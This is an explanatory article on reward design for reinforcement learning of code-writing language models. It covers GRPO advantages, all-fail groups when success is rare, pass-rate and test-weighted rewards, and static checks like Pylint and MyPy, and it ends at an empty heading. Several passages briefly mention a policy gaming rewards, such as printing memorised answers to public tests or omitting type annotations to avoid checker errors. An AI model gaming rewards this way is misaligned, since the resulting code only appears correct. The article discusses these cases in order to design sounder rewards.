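# Rewards for reinforcement learning on code when success is rare: running tests versus static checks

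## Reinforcement learning on code, and why rare success stalls it

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score, and is updated so that higher-scoring actions become more likely. The method suits language models that write computer programs well, because a computer can do the scoring by running each program and comparing its output with the right answer. Developers usually apply it last, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and code and has then been trained to imitate worked solutions, a stage called supervised fine-tuning.

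Reinforcement learning depends on differences in score between attempts. If some programs for a task work and others do not, the update can favour the ones that work. If the task is so hard that none of them works, they all get the same score and the update has nothing to favour. Some researchers therefore score the code without running it, using a parser, a compiler, a type checker or a linter (a tool that reads source code and reports likely defects and style problems). These tools can give different scores to programs that fail every test, but a program can get full marks from them and still do the wrong thing.

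### The training loop

A training step begins with a batch of tasks, each a problem statement with tests attached. The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over programs for each task. Sampling from it ten times for one task generally yields ten different programs. Each sample is a rollout, and the rollouts for one task form a group. (When the model works as an agent that opens files and runs commands, a rollout is one whole attempt at the task.) The training software gives every rollout a reward, then changes the model's parameters to make the tokens, or word fragments, of the better rollouts more probable and those of the worse ones less probable. It then repeats the process with new rollouts from the updated policy. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 32 programming problems per step and 10 rollouts for each, or 320 rollouts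 per update.

A reward of 0.5 is good on a task where the policy usually gets 0.1, but poor on one where it usually gets 0.9. The software therefore subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from each rollout's reward. The difference is the rollout's advantage. Training makes the program more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a larger change. PPO and GRPO, two algorithms widely used on code, differ mainly in how they estimate the baseline.

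Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value model, alongside the policy. The value model predicts the remaining reward from the partly written answer, and this prediction serves as the baseline. PPO also limits how far one update can move the policy. The objective in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) uses the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1, commonly 0.8 to 1.2.

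GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, keeps the band and drops the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, gives two reasons. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a great deal of memory and computation. And the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a network that predicts accurately at every token before that. GRPO's substitute is simple: sample several answers to the same question and use their average reward as the baseline. Write r for a rollout's reward, m for the mean reward of its group and s for the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage A is then

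A = (r − m) / s

and every token of the rollout gets the same value. Many later systems leave out the division and use

A = r − m

Suppose one program in a group of ten passes its tests and earns 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Subtracting the mean gives the passing program an advantage of 0.9 and each failing one −0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation changes these to 3 and about −0.33. If five of the ten pass, the division changes 0.5 and −0.5 to 1 and −1. The division therefore enlarges advantages more in lopsided groups than in balanced ones, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies as a bias by question difficulty.

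Either way, the size of the update depends on disagreement within the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived the relation exactly for rewards of 0 and 1. If k of G rollouts pass, the update for that task points from the failing programs toward the passing ones, and it scales with

s = √(k(G − k)) / G

Without the division, it scales with s squared. For ten rollouts, s is 0.5 when five pass, 0.3 when one passes, and 0 when none or all of them do. In that last case, the group is a zero-signal group. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the step. Dividing by s doesn't help because it gives zero over zero, and standard GRPO sets the advantage to zero in this case, as *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) notes.

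PPO avoids this problem only briefly, even though its baseline does not come from the group. While the value model still predicts some success, failing programs get negative advantages, which push the policy away from those programs but not toward any that work. Once the value model learns to predict zero reward, the advantages fade too. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) make the same general point in *Beyond Execution*, that both PPO and GRPO need rewards that vary.

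### What the reward measures

The training aims for functional correctness, which Wang and colleagues define as producing the expected output for all valid inputs. No finite number of runs can establish this for most programs, so training relies on tests. A test is typically an input paired with the output a correct program should give. The software runs each rollout in a sandbox, usually with a time limit, and computes an execution-based reward from the tests it passes. The strictest form, pass/fail, gives 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A pass-rate reward instead gives partial credit equal to the share of tests passed. The 7,436 training problems that Wang and colleagues used have 104 tests each on average. Under a pass/fail reward, a program that passes 103 of 104 tests but fails on one edge case gets 0, the same as an empty file.

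An execution-free reward is computed without running the code. If it comes from a fixed tool such as a parser or a linter, it is a static check. Ouyang and colleagues tried two static checks on Python code. The first uses Python's own parser and gives 1 for grammatical code and 0 for anything else. The second uses the linter Pylint and divides its overall score, which ranges from 0 to 10, by ten. Pylint looks for problems such as undefined names, unreachable code and unused variables, which it can detect without any information about what the program was supposed to do.

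Researchers call a reward dense if it distinguishes most rollouts from one another, and sparse if it is the same, usually zero, for nearly all of them. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than fifty papers in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*. They judge execution the most faithful reward for generating code from a description, and name its sparsity as the main challenge. Whether a reward is dense also depends on the policy and the task. A pass/fail score separates the rollouts in a group on tasks the policy solves half the time, but gives almost all of them zero on tasks it solves once in a thousand tries. A parser check stops distinguishing rollouts when all of them parse, because they all get 1 and their advantages are zero, just as if every program had failed.

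Four benchmarks recur in this field, all of which score programs by running them against tests:

- HumanEval has 164 hand-written problems that ask for a short Python function from its signature and description.
- MBPP has roughly a thousand brief Python exercises at beginner level.
- LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems with their release dates, so that evaluators can pick ones newer than a model's training data.
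- APPS has 10,000 problems from coding websites, ranging from introductory exercises to competition level.

The usual measure on them is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled program passes all the tests for a problem.

### The arithmetic of rare success

Suppose each of the G rollouts in a group passes independently with probability p. They all fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all pass with probability p^G, which is negligible when p is small. The table gives the probability that they all fail.

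| Rollouts in the group | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.6% | 96.1% | 65.6% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.4% | 34.9% |
| 64 | 93.8% | 52.6% | 0.1% |
| 256 | 77.4% | 7.6% | below 0.1% |

With ten rollouts per group, a task that the policy solves one time in ten gives a usable group about two times in three. If the policy solves the task one time in a thousand, about one group in a hundred is usable. When the number of rollouts G times the success rate p is well below 1, Gp closely approximates the chance that a group is usable.

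Each of the other 99 groups takes as much compute to generate and evaluate as a useful one, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out. They can also dilute the signal from useful groups. Where the loss is an average over the whole batch, rollouts with zero advantage add nothing to the sum but still count in the divisor, so if they make up half the batch, the update is half as large as it would be without them. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes this dilution and confirms it in a text-based household game, where cutting the zero-advantage share from about 40% to 28% made the measured gradient 1.16 times as large.

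All-pass groups waste computation in the same way, but they arise on tasks the policy can already do. All-fail groups are more serious because they arise on tasks where the policy has not yet produced a success to learn from, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues.

The obvious remedy is a larger group. *sGPO* (2026) proposes a rule of thumb of about 1/p rollouts for a task with success rate p, the size at which exactly one success is the most likely outcome. That means 100 rollouts at p = 0.01 and 1,000 at p = 0.001. Even groups of that size contain at least one success only about 63% of the time. A larger group also brings the average update closer to what an unlimited group would give. By Bay and Yearick's formula, a group of eight gives on average only about half of that update on a task with 5% success. Reaching 95% of it takes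 69 rollouts on such a task, compared with 11 on a task the policy solves half the time.

A larger group does not make any single program more likely to work. With a fixed budget of 10,240 rollouts at p = 0.01, about 102 will pass however they are grouped. In groups of 10, those successes land in about 98 different groups. In groups of 256, there are only 40 groups, and about 37 of them contain a success. At p = 0.001, about 10 groups contain a success with the small size and 9 with the large one, so the grouping hardly matters and only a bigger budget would help.

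The best evidence on how much this matters for learning comes from outside programming. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the right move is to switch to another. They controlled how often the models had seen that switch. On the same budget of 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of 4 or 16, and 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. They attribute this to a second success in the same group adding little, since the first already sets the direction. Across 400 runs, the number of groups expected to contain a winning switch, which they could compute before training, predicted success. With about 35 such groups, a run had even odds of learning to switch.

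Below that threshold, training made the switch less likely. When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it. The updates kept rewarding the familiar tool, and the switch's already low probability fell by a quarter to a half. In the less extreme cases, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch when given four to eight times the budget. The figure of 35 comes from that puzzle world, with models of at most 85 million parameters and one training recipe, so it isn't a guide for planning coding runs. The reasoning about groups, however, doesn't depend on anything specific to puzzles. *GlyphBench* (2026) reports a result in the same direction on the game Snake, where groups of 32 reached a final return of 0.824 on the easy level and groups of 512 reached 0.585 after the same 25,600 rollouts. The larger groups also had fewer updates, which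 could account for some or all of the gap.

Another option is to discard the groups that give no signal, as DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does. It keeps drawing tasks until the batch is full of mixed groups. This removes the dilution, but generating the discarded groups still takes compute. At p = 0.001 and ten rollouts per group, each usable group requires about 1,000 sampled programs.

### What training runs show

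Real training sets mix easy and hard tasks, so no single p describes them. Wang and colleagues measured the share of groups that carried no signal while training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on contest-style problems. The model could revise its program up to three times after seeing the test results. Under a pass/fail reward, the share was typically 60 to 70%. Their method, VeRPO, which adds partial credit for individual tests, kept it below 25% for most of training.

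The 60 to 70% figure counts groups in which every attempt passes as well as groups in which every attempt fails. It could come from a uniform success chance of about 4%, or from a training set in which the model always solves a third of the problems, never solves another third, and sometimes solves the rest. These two situations need quite different remedies.

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports groups where every attempt failed separately from groups where every attempt passed. Its tasks are bugs planted in real software repositories, and a repair earns a reward of 1 only if the patch applies, the broken tests pass again and the other designated tests keep passing. With four attempts per bug, 47 of 63 groups failed entirely, 3 passed entirely and 13 were mixed. Nearly four in five groups were therefore empty, almost all because every attempt failed.

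They also tested larger groups on a different pool of tasks, keeping the model fixed. Going from four attempts per task to eight raised the share of mixed groups from 49.4% to 55.3%, but lowered the share of all-fail groups only from 34.9% to 32.1%. If every task had the same p, doubling the group size would have squared the all-fail share, taking it to about 12%. Most of the failing tasks must therefore have had success chances so low that four more attempts made little difference. In full training runs, doubling the group size improved the final scores on two benchmarks by 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points, far less than the variation between repeated evaluations.

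Mathematics problems show a similar tail. Bay and Yearick used 64 recorded attempts by the model Llama-3.1-8B at each of 215,608 problems to calculate how often groups of various sizes would be empty. The share of empty groups falls from 44% at eight rollouts to 17% at 64. About 11% of the problems were solved in either all 64 attempts or none.

DiffuCoder, a diffusion language model, is an extreme case. Most language models write a program from left to right, but a diffusion model starts from fully masked text and fills it in over many passes, in any order. Ouyang and colleagues trained DiffuCoder with ten rollouts per problem and plotted two rewards. The format reward, which only checks that the answer contains extractable code, quickly rose to nearly 1, while the test reward stayed near zero for the entire run. Their paper describes the test reward as pass/fail in one place and as a pass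 rate in another. If it was a pass rate, the programs seldom passed even individual tests. By the end, neither reward provided much training signal, because almost every rollout had the right format and almost none did what the problem asked. Ouyang and colleagues considered sampling more rollouts, but they warn that this takes substantially more computation and may still give unstable feedback when success is very rare.

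Developers can respond by basing the reward on more detailed results from running the program, such as how many tests it passed and which ones. They can instead compute the reward from the source code alone, which lets them grade programs that fail every test, but the grade is less closely tied to whether the programs work. Or they can keep the strict test reward and raise p with easier tasks, hints or demonstrations until some of the sampled programs pass.

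## Rewards from running tests

The policy outputs plain text, often reasoning followed by a program, so the training software must first extract the program. A common method is to ask for the code in a marked block and take the block's contents. In *RLPF*, where the tasks are to speed up an existing source file, Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) instead ask for a JSON object with the complete new file in one field. An answer without a usable program can't be run and normally gets the lowest reward.

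The software then runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts memory, running time and access to the rest of the machine. The time limit has to let a correct but slow program finish while still stopping an infinite loop. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, set the limit at three times the running time of a known correct solution, with a minimum of 10 seconds and a maximum of 30.

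For a contest problem, the software runs the program on each test's input and compares its output with the expected one. For a change to a software repository, it applies the policy's patch and runs the project's own tests. Some of these tests fail before the change and should pass after it (fail-to-pass tests), while others already pass and must keep passing (pass-to-pass tests).

All of this assumes that the tests are sound. When Luo, Tan and colleagues built the training set for DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter coding model, they found that several public collections contained coding problems with flawed or missing tests, and they kept only problems whose official solution passed every test. Repository tests can also give different results from one run to the next, which makes the advantages computed from them partly random. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a check for this in which the fail-to-pass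 and pass-to-pass tests must behave as expected, before and after the reference patch, in eight reruns.

The result on test j, o_j, is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it crashes, runs out of time or gives the wrong answer. With m tests, each program has m results, which the software must combine into a single reward.

### Pass/fail

The pass/fail reward is the product of the test results:

R = o_1 × o_2 × … × o_m

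DeepCoder rewarded a program only if it passed the problem's 15 most challenging tests, judged by input length, within 6 to 12 seconds, according to *Open, Compact Code Generator*. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* explains that it gave no partial credit because doing so could teach the model to print memorised answers to public tests or to handle simple cases without solving the problem.

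Training on 24,000 problems raised the model's LiveCodeBench score from 53.0% to 60.6%. This is weak evidence about tasks where success is rare, because a model that starts at 53% succeeds often, and many of its groups will contain both passes and failures.

### Scoring the stage of failure

A reward can rank failed programs by how far they get. For example, a program that runs to the end and prints the wrong answer can score higher than one that compiles and then crashes. *CodeRL* (2022), built on a 770-million-parameter model, is an early example of this approach. Jing and colleagues use a newer scale with much smaller steps.

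| Outcome | *CodeRL* | Jing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No program found | no separate value | −0.05 |
| Does not compile | −1.0 | 0 |
| Crashes | −0.6 | +0.05 |
| Runs, but fails a test | −0.3 | +0.10 |
| Passes every test | +1.0 | +0.15 to +1.26 |

*CodeRL* states that using such values directly can make the updates noisy and training unstable, so it subtracts a baseline, which is the score of the program the model writes when it always picks its most probable next token. If that program crashes (−0.6) and a sampled one runs but fails a test (−0.3), the sampled program counts as 0.3 better than the baseline, and training makes it more likely even though it is wrong. *CodeRL* also trains a second network to predict the test outcome from the code, and uses its predictions to weight the update token by token.

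Jing and colleagues want fast code, so their reward gives correct programs a range of scores based on speed. Each task comes with a slow baseline program and an expert's faster version. A correct program is scored on how much of the running-time gap between the two it closes, with small bonuses for beating the baseline and matching the expert. A minimum score of 0.15 for correct programs keeps them above every wrong one.

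Their groups have eight rollouts. Suppose five don't compile, two crash and one runs but prints the wrong answer. Under pass/fail, this is a zero-signal group. On the ladder, the mean reward is 0.025, and the advantages before division are −0.025, +0.025 and +0.075, respectively. Standard GRPO then divides these by the standard deviation, about 0.035, giving −0.7, +0.7 and +2.1. A single passing program in a group of eight gets about +2.6 under pass/fail. So although the ladder's steps are small compared with the reward for a correct program, they produce an update of ordinary size when every program in the group fails.

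Their effect also fades once the model writes correct programs. If the program with the wrong answer had been correct and as fast as the expert's, it would have earned 1.26. The mean reward would then be 0.17, and both the crashing programs and the ones that don't compile would get negative advantages.

The graded reward has few levels, however. Once the policy reliably writes programs that run, nearly all its failures are wrong outputs, which again receive the same reward.

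Jing and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 1,413 tasks in six languages and tested it on 306 others. The share of correct programs rose from 11.1% to 54.6%. It reached 39.5% without the ladder, but 50.0% with a plain pass/fail reward, which has no ladder either. Removing either speed bonus, which affects no failing program, gave 40.5% or 39.9%, about the same drop as removing the ladder. The pass/fail and speed-bonus results weaken the evidence for staged rewards. Perhaps the parts work only together, or the full run was a lucky one. Each variant had a single run, and the researchers conclude that the comparison can't establish that any one component is necessary.

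The ladder did not clearly reduce even the failures it directly addresses. After training with the full reward, 90 of the 306 test programs failed to compile or run, compared with 60 after pass/fail training.

### Pass rate

The pass rate gives credit for each test:

R = (o_1 + o_2 + … + o_m) / m

With 100 tests, the reward can take 101 values, so ties are much less common. Li and colleagues compared this reward with pass/fail on Python contest problems, keeping everything else the same. Each run had 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 rollouts per problem. They used GRPO and also RLOO, a similar algorithm that uses the average reward of the other rollouts in the group as its baseline and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives their test scores in percent. Pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 sampled programs passes every test.

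| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, pass/fail | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, pass/fail | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With the DeepSeek model and GRPO, the pass rate sped up early learning, but this advantage disappeared. By the end of training, it gave no reliable gain in pass@1, and pass@16 was about two points lower in all four comparisons. After GRPO training, the DeepSeek model still left 774 of the 3,521 training problems unsolved under both rewards, and these are the problems where partial credit should have helped most. Only 97 problems had different outcomes under the two rewards, and the better outcomes were split almost evenly between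 the two.

The reward was dense enough, since 77.5% of groups with any signal contained at least three different pass rates. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the updates made correct solutions more probable. From an early stage of training, they took 392 problems on which none of the 16 rollouts passed every test, and used a stronger model to find a correct solution to each. One small update based on the failing rollouts and their pass rates barely changed the probability of the correct solution. The same kind of update clearly raised it when they added a reworded correct solution to the group with a reward of 1.

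Updating on one failing rollout at a time showed why. Some rollouts made the correct solution more probable and others made it less probable, and these effects largely cancelled in the combined update. In one example, the task is to compute, for each cell of a grid, the product of all the other cells modulo 12345. A brute-force program multiplies everything into one enormous integer and divides, passing 84% of the tests before the time limit stops it. Another program takes a more promising approach but contains a repairable logical error and passes fewer tests. The pass-rate reward makes the brute-force program more likely and the other program less likely.

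To see how common this is, they had a language model sort the failing programs into near misses and wrong approaches. Of the 318 problems with both kinds, 116 (36.5%) had a wrong approach that outscored every near miss. That share stayed between 29% and 37% when they changed the judging model and its instructions. The share of problems on which training would promote a wrong approach and demote a near miss varied more. It was 57% with the original judge but as low as 22% with stricter ones.

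A probe of one update, measured against one correct solution, can't rule out slower progress over many updates. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives some reason to expect such progress. It used families of synthetic coding problems that the model had failed in every one of many attempts. After a long period of near-zero reward, the trained models rose abruptly to near-perfect accuracy. Their training included a warm-up with dense rewards, which Li and colleagues identify as pass rates, followed by pass/fail. When Li and colleagues made the same switch a third of the way through their own training, pass@1 was 40.6%, the same as with pass/fail throughout. But their model could already solve most of its training problems, so it could earn pass/fail rewards from the start. The synthetic experiments also used a curriculum and replay of earlier successes, so their results can't be credited to the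 warm-up alone. The pass rate is probably most useful for getting a run started when no program passes every test.

The pass rate works less well as a reward on repository tasks because most of their tests pass before the policy does anything. Suppose a project has 95 pass-to-pass tests and 5 fail-to-pass tests. A patch that changes nothing scores 0.95, while a patch that fixes all five failures but breaks six other tests scores 0.94. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on such tasks, and its performance collapsed early when the reward was the raw pass rate. Using the harmonic mean of the two groups' pass rates prevented the collapse, since a patch that fixes nothing then scores zero. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from real repositories, the model scored 34.5% with the harmonic mean and 34.6% with a pass/fail reward.

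### Weighting the tests

The pass rate counts every test equally. One alternative is to give hard tests more weight. *MiMo* (2025) took this idea from the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants earn points for subtasks of varying difficulty. It sorts tests into levels by how often programs pass them. Under its strict scheme, a program earns a level's points only by passing every test at that level and at all easier ones. Its soft scheme divides each level's points equally among the tests at that level. Li and colleagues tried an approximation of this method with fixed weights and got 40.4% pass@1, again no better than with a pass/fail reward.

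Wang and colleagues argue that difficulty is only half the problem. VeRPO starts from a general weighted sum:

R = w_1 o_1 + w_2 o_2 + … + w_m o_m

Let ρ_j be the share of the group's programs that pass test j. The group's mean reward is then the sum of w_j ρ_j, and subtracting it from a program's reward gives

A = w_1 (o_1 − ρ_1) + … + w_m (o_m − ρ_m)

Each test contributes separately to a program's advantage. If 90% of programs pass a test, passing it adds only 0.1 times the test's weight, while failing it subtracts 0.9 times the weight. If 10% pass, passing adds 0.9 times the weight and failing subtracts 0.1 times. Passing one hard test can therefore raise a program's advantage a lot, but failing a few easy tests can cancel that gain, and easy tests are usually far more numerous. Suppose a test counts as easy when more than 80% of Qwen3-8B's programs pass it before training. By that measure,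 over 90% of the tests were easy for 53% of the problems in TACO, a large collection of contest problems. The imbalance grew during training as the policy learned to pass tests of medium difficulty.

Wang and colleagues call this cardinality bias. To correct it, they divide each test's weight by the number of tests of similar difficulty. The count comes from a smooth estimate,

N_j = Σ_k exp(−(ρ_j − ρ_k)² / 2σ²)

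which adds nearly 1 for every test k with a pass rate close to that of test j and nearly 0 for tests far away. The width σ is half the standard deviation of the problem's test pass rates. The weight is

w_j = exp(−2ρ_j) / (N_j + δ)

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The numerator favours hard tests, and the denominator makes a crowd of similar tests share its influence. The software recalculates both from every new group, so a test loses weight as the policy learns to pass it.

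For example, a group of ten programs might be run on a problem with nine easy tests and one hard one. Nine of the ten pass any given easy test, and only one passes the hard test. Six programs pass all nine easy tests, and three pass eight. The last passes only three easy tests, but it also passes the hard one. The ten programs' advantages, calculated without dividing by the standard deviation, are as follows.

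| Programs | Tests passed | Pass rate | Difficulty weights only | VeRPO weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | All nine easy | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| Three | Eight easy | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| One | Three easy and the hard one | −0.42 | −0.11 | +0.64 |

Using the pass rate as the reward gives the lowest score to the only program that solved the hard test. With difficulty weights alone, the hard test counts about five times as much as an easy one, but the six easy tests the program failed still outweigh it. VeRPO also divides the easy tests' weights by nine, which gives the program by far the highest reward.

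Whether a program deserves a larger reward for passing the hard test depends on the test. If the test is a large input that only an efficient algorithm can finish in time, a program that passes it probably contains something worth keeping. If programs rarely pass the test only because its answer is an unusual "NO", a program that always prints "NO" would pass it too. If none of the ten programs passed the hard test, it would add nothing to any reward, whatever its weight.

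VeRPO also rewards passing the whole test suite. A rollout that ends with every test passed earns 1, and all others earn 0. The policy can revise its program, so the reward is reduced by 5% for each attempt used. VeRPO calculates one advantage from this reward and another from the weighted tests, then adds them. When no rollout solves the problem, only the weighted tests contribute.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each part alone and with all of them together. The table shows pass@1 on Codeforces contest problems. Ordinary GRPO with a pass/fail reward scored 31.61.

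| Reward for individual tests | On its own | With the whole-suite reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 34.68 |
| Pass rate | 29.41 | 35.75 |
| Difficulty weights only | 35.23 | 35.11 |
| VeRPO weights | 37.62 | 40.44 |

The raw pass rate did worse than pass/fail, although it comes from real execution and is much denser. Like VeRPO, it greatly reduced the share of zero-signal groups, but that doesn't help if the signal favours the wrong programs.

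On Codeforces, VeRPO scores 8.83 points higher than ordinary GRPO. Without the weighted tests, it scores 34.68, which is about six points lower but still about three above GRPO, so the discount for extra attempts and the other changes to GRPO probably contributed too. The gain was largest on Codeforces, but averaged over six benchmarks it was 3.12 points with repeated attempts and 1.26 with a single attempt, which is closer to the small differences Li and colleagues found.

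Xu and colleagues independently tested an adaptation of VeRPO on repositories. It scored 34.5% on SWE-bench Verified, about the same as pass/fail rewards at 34.6%. On the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, whose issues need larger changes across several files, it scored 19.5%, compared with 16.5% for pass/fail rewards.

Their own method, CodeLift, treats tests that pass and fail on exactly the same patches as one test, because they probably check the same thing. It also treats patches with identical results as one, and weights each group of tests by the share of distinct patches that fail it. In the ten-test example, the six easy tests that only the last program fails would merge into a single group with an eighth of the total weight, while the hard test would get half. The last program would score 0.875, and the programs that pass all nine easy tests would score 0.5. CodeLift reached 38.3% on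 SWE-bench Verified, clearly above the VeRPO adaptation, and 20.2% on SWE-bench Pro, less than a point above it.

### Crediting the part that went wrong

Most of these methods assign one advantage to a whole program, so forty good lines get the same training signal as one faulty comparison. The problem is larger with an agent, because one rollout may contain both a good early edit and a later edit that breaks it.

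For agents, CodeLift scores intermediate versions of the repository. Agents often run their own tests while working, and Xu and colleagues use those moments as checkpoints. They run the full hidden test suite on each saved version and credit the actions leading up to it according to that version's score. Adding these checkpoints to the harmonic-mean reward raised the score from 34.5% to 35.6% on SWE-bench Verified and from 16.9% to 19.4% on SWE-bench Pro.

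For single programs, Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, go down to the faulty expression. Their method, EGCA, needs one correct reference solution for each problem. A helper language model reads it and lists structural constraints, such as which data structures to use, and the policy sees these in its prompt. The reward is the pass rate, or zero if the program breaks a constraint. EGCA then decides where in the program to apply the advantage:

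1. If the program doesn't compile or crashes, the advantage goes to the tokens that the error message points to.
2. If it breaks a constraint, or its structure is too different from the reference for a comparison, every token shares the advantage as usual. The same applies if it passes all the tests.
3. If it runs, resembles the reference and still fails, EGCA runs both programs on the first failing test and records the values of their variables at matching points. The helper model finds the earliest point where the two records differ, and the tokens at that point get the entire advantage. All other tokens get none.

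Kumar and colleagues illustrate the third case with a function that should return the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence of a list. The program compares numbers using "greater than or equal to" where it should use "greater than", so it returns 4 instead of 3 for the list 1, 3, 3, 5. The two runs agree until the program compares the two 3s, so only the comparison receives the negative advantage.

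The EGCA experiments trained DeepSeek-Coder, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, on a cleaned version of APPS with 16 rollouts per problem. EGCA scored 82.1% on HumanEval and 68.9% on MBPP, compared with 79.0% and 67.4% for ordinary GRPO, and training took 18% longer. The HumanEval difference is about five of 164 problems. Where the advantage is placed seems to matter, since putting it on the last divergence lowered the HumanEval score to 80.2%, and putting it on a random executed part of the program lowered it to 79.6%.

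EGCA needs a capable helper model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter helper, it scored 78.9% on HumanEval, no better than GRPO, and 66.1% on MBPP, worse than GRPO. The trained policy still beat the helper's own HumanEval score of 70.7%, which Kumar and colleagues take as evidence that the policy wasn't simply copying the helper's knowledge. But the policy had scored 78.6% before any training, so this is weak evidence.

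Training with this formula can also make a mistake more likely. A failing program that passes more tests than its group's average has a positive advantage, and EGCA places all of it on the tokens where the program first goes wrong.

Kumar and colleagues argue that once a model writes reasonable programs, the main obstacle is poor credit assignment rather than sparse reward. Their training data fits this condition, since about 45% of the sampled programs were correct and another 35% ran but failed some test. They recommend using the method late in training because it helps little when the policy is weak and most of its programs don't compile or have the wrong structure. It also can't help with a zero-signal group, because there is no advantage to assign.

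## Rewards from reading the code without running it

When every program in a group fails its tests, the programs can still differ a great deal. One may not parse, another may use an undefined variable, and a third may be clean code for a slightly different problem. Static checks turn some of these differences into rewards. The table lists six checks, roughly from the least demanding to the most specialised. None of them uses the problem statement.

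| Check | What it examines | Reward | A bug it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The policy's whole answer | 0 or 1 | Any bug in the code |
| Parser | Grammar | 0 or 1 | A misspelled variable name |
| Compiler | Grammar, plus names and types in some languages | 0 or 1 | A read past the end of an array |
| Type checker | The kinds of value that each expression can have | 0 or 1 | A subtraction in the wrong order |
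| Linter | Likely defects and style | Graded, 0 to 1 | A wrong formula |
| Security analyser | Paths from untrusted input to dangerous calls | 0 or 1 | A safe database query that fetches the wrong rows |

### From extraction to type checking

The extraction check is the format reward that Ouyang and colleagues used with DiffuCoder. Any non-empty code earns it, even a code block containing only the word "hello".

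A parser builds a syntax tree, which represents the program as nested statements and expressions. The parser fails on an unclosed bracket, but it doesn't check whether names refer to anything. In Python, even the bare word `hello` parses, as a reference to a variable of that name.

How much compiling checks beyond parsing depends on the language. Python's compile step catches only a few more mistakes, such as a return statement outside any function. A Java or Rust compiler also checks that every name has a declaration and that the types fit together, so it rejects many programs that parse. So in a training set that mixes languages, the same reward for compiling is harder to earn in some languages than in others. Counting the compiler's error messages would give a graded score, but a single missing declaration can produce dozens of messages.

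Python needs a separate tool to check types, and *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses MyPy. MyPy works out the type of each expression and reports mismatches, such as a function that should return an integer but returns a string. By default, it skips the body of any function that has no type annotations, so a policy could avoid most errors by leaving them out. Yao and colleagues therefore count a missing annotation as a defect too. Their reward is 1 if the checker finds no defects and 0 otherwise, so one missing annotation lowers the reward as much as ten type errors. A function that returns the smallest number in a list instead of the largest still gets a reward of 1, because its type is correct.

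### Pylint's score

A linter reports many kinds of problem, so it can give a graded reward. Pylint sorts its messages into errors (probable bugs), warnings, refactoring suggestions and violations of coding conventions. Pylint's *Standard Checkers* gives the default formula for the overall score:

score = max(0, 10 − 10 × (5E + W + R + C) / S)

Here E, W, R and C are the numbers of messages of each kind, and S is the number of statements in the program. If a fatal problem stops Pylint from processing the file, the score is 0. The reward is the score divided by ten.

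Each warning or style message subtracts 10/S points, where S is the number of statements, and each error subtracts 50/S. One error therefore lowers the score of a 50-statement program by one point, but reduces the score of a program with five or fewer statements to zero. The score can't go below zero, so further errors make no difference. Pylint versions before 2.13.0 could give negative scores. Ouyang and colleagues keep the Pylint version and rules fixed so that the same program gets the same reward throughout training.

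They run Pylint only on code that parses, because its analysis is unreliable otherwise. The formula also requires code that parses, since Pylint counts statements by walking the syntax tree.

Style rules can largely determine a Pylint score. Pylint's *Tutorial* checks a 19-statement script that encodes and decodes text by shifting letters. The script scores 4.74 and gets ten messages, one for a missing docstring (a description at the top of the file) and nine for names. Pylint treats the script's variables as constants because they sit outside any function, and its default rules require constants to be in capitals. Adding the docstring and allowing lower-case names raises the score to 8.95 without changing what the script does. Ouyang and colleagues ask the policy for scripts that read input and print output. Such scripts often keep their variables outside functions, so many would lose points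 in the same way under the default rules.

### A tidy wrong program and an untidy correct one

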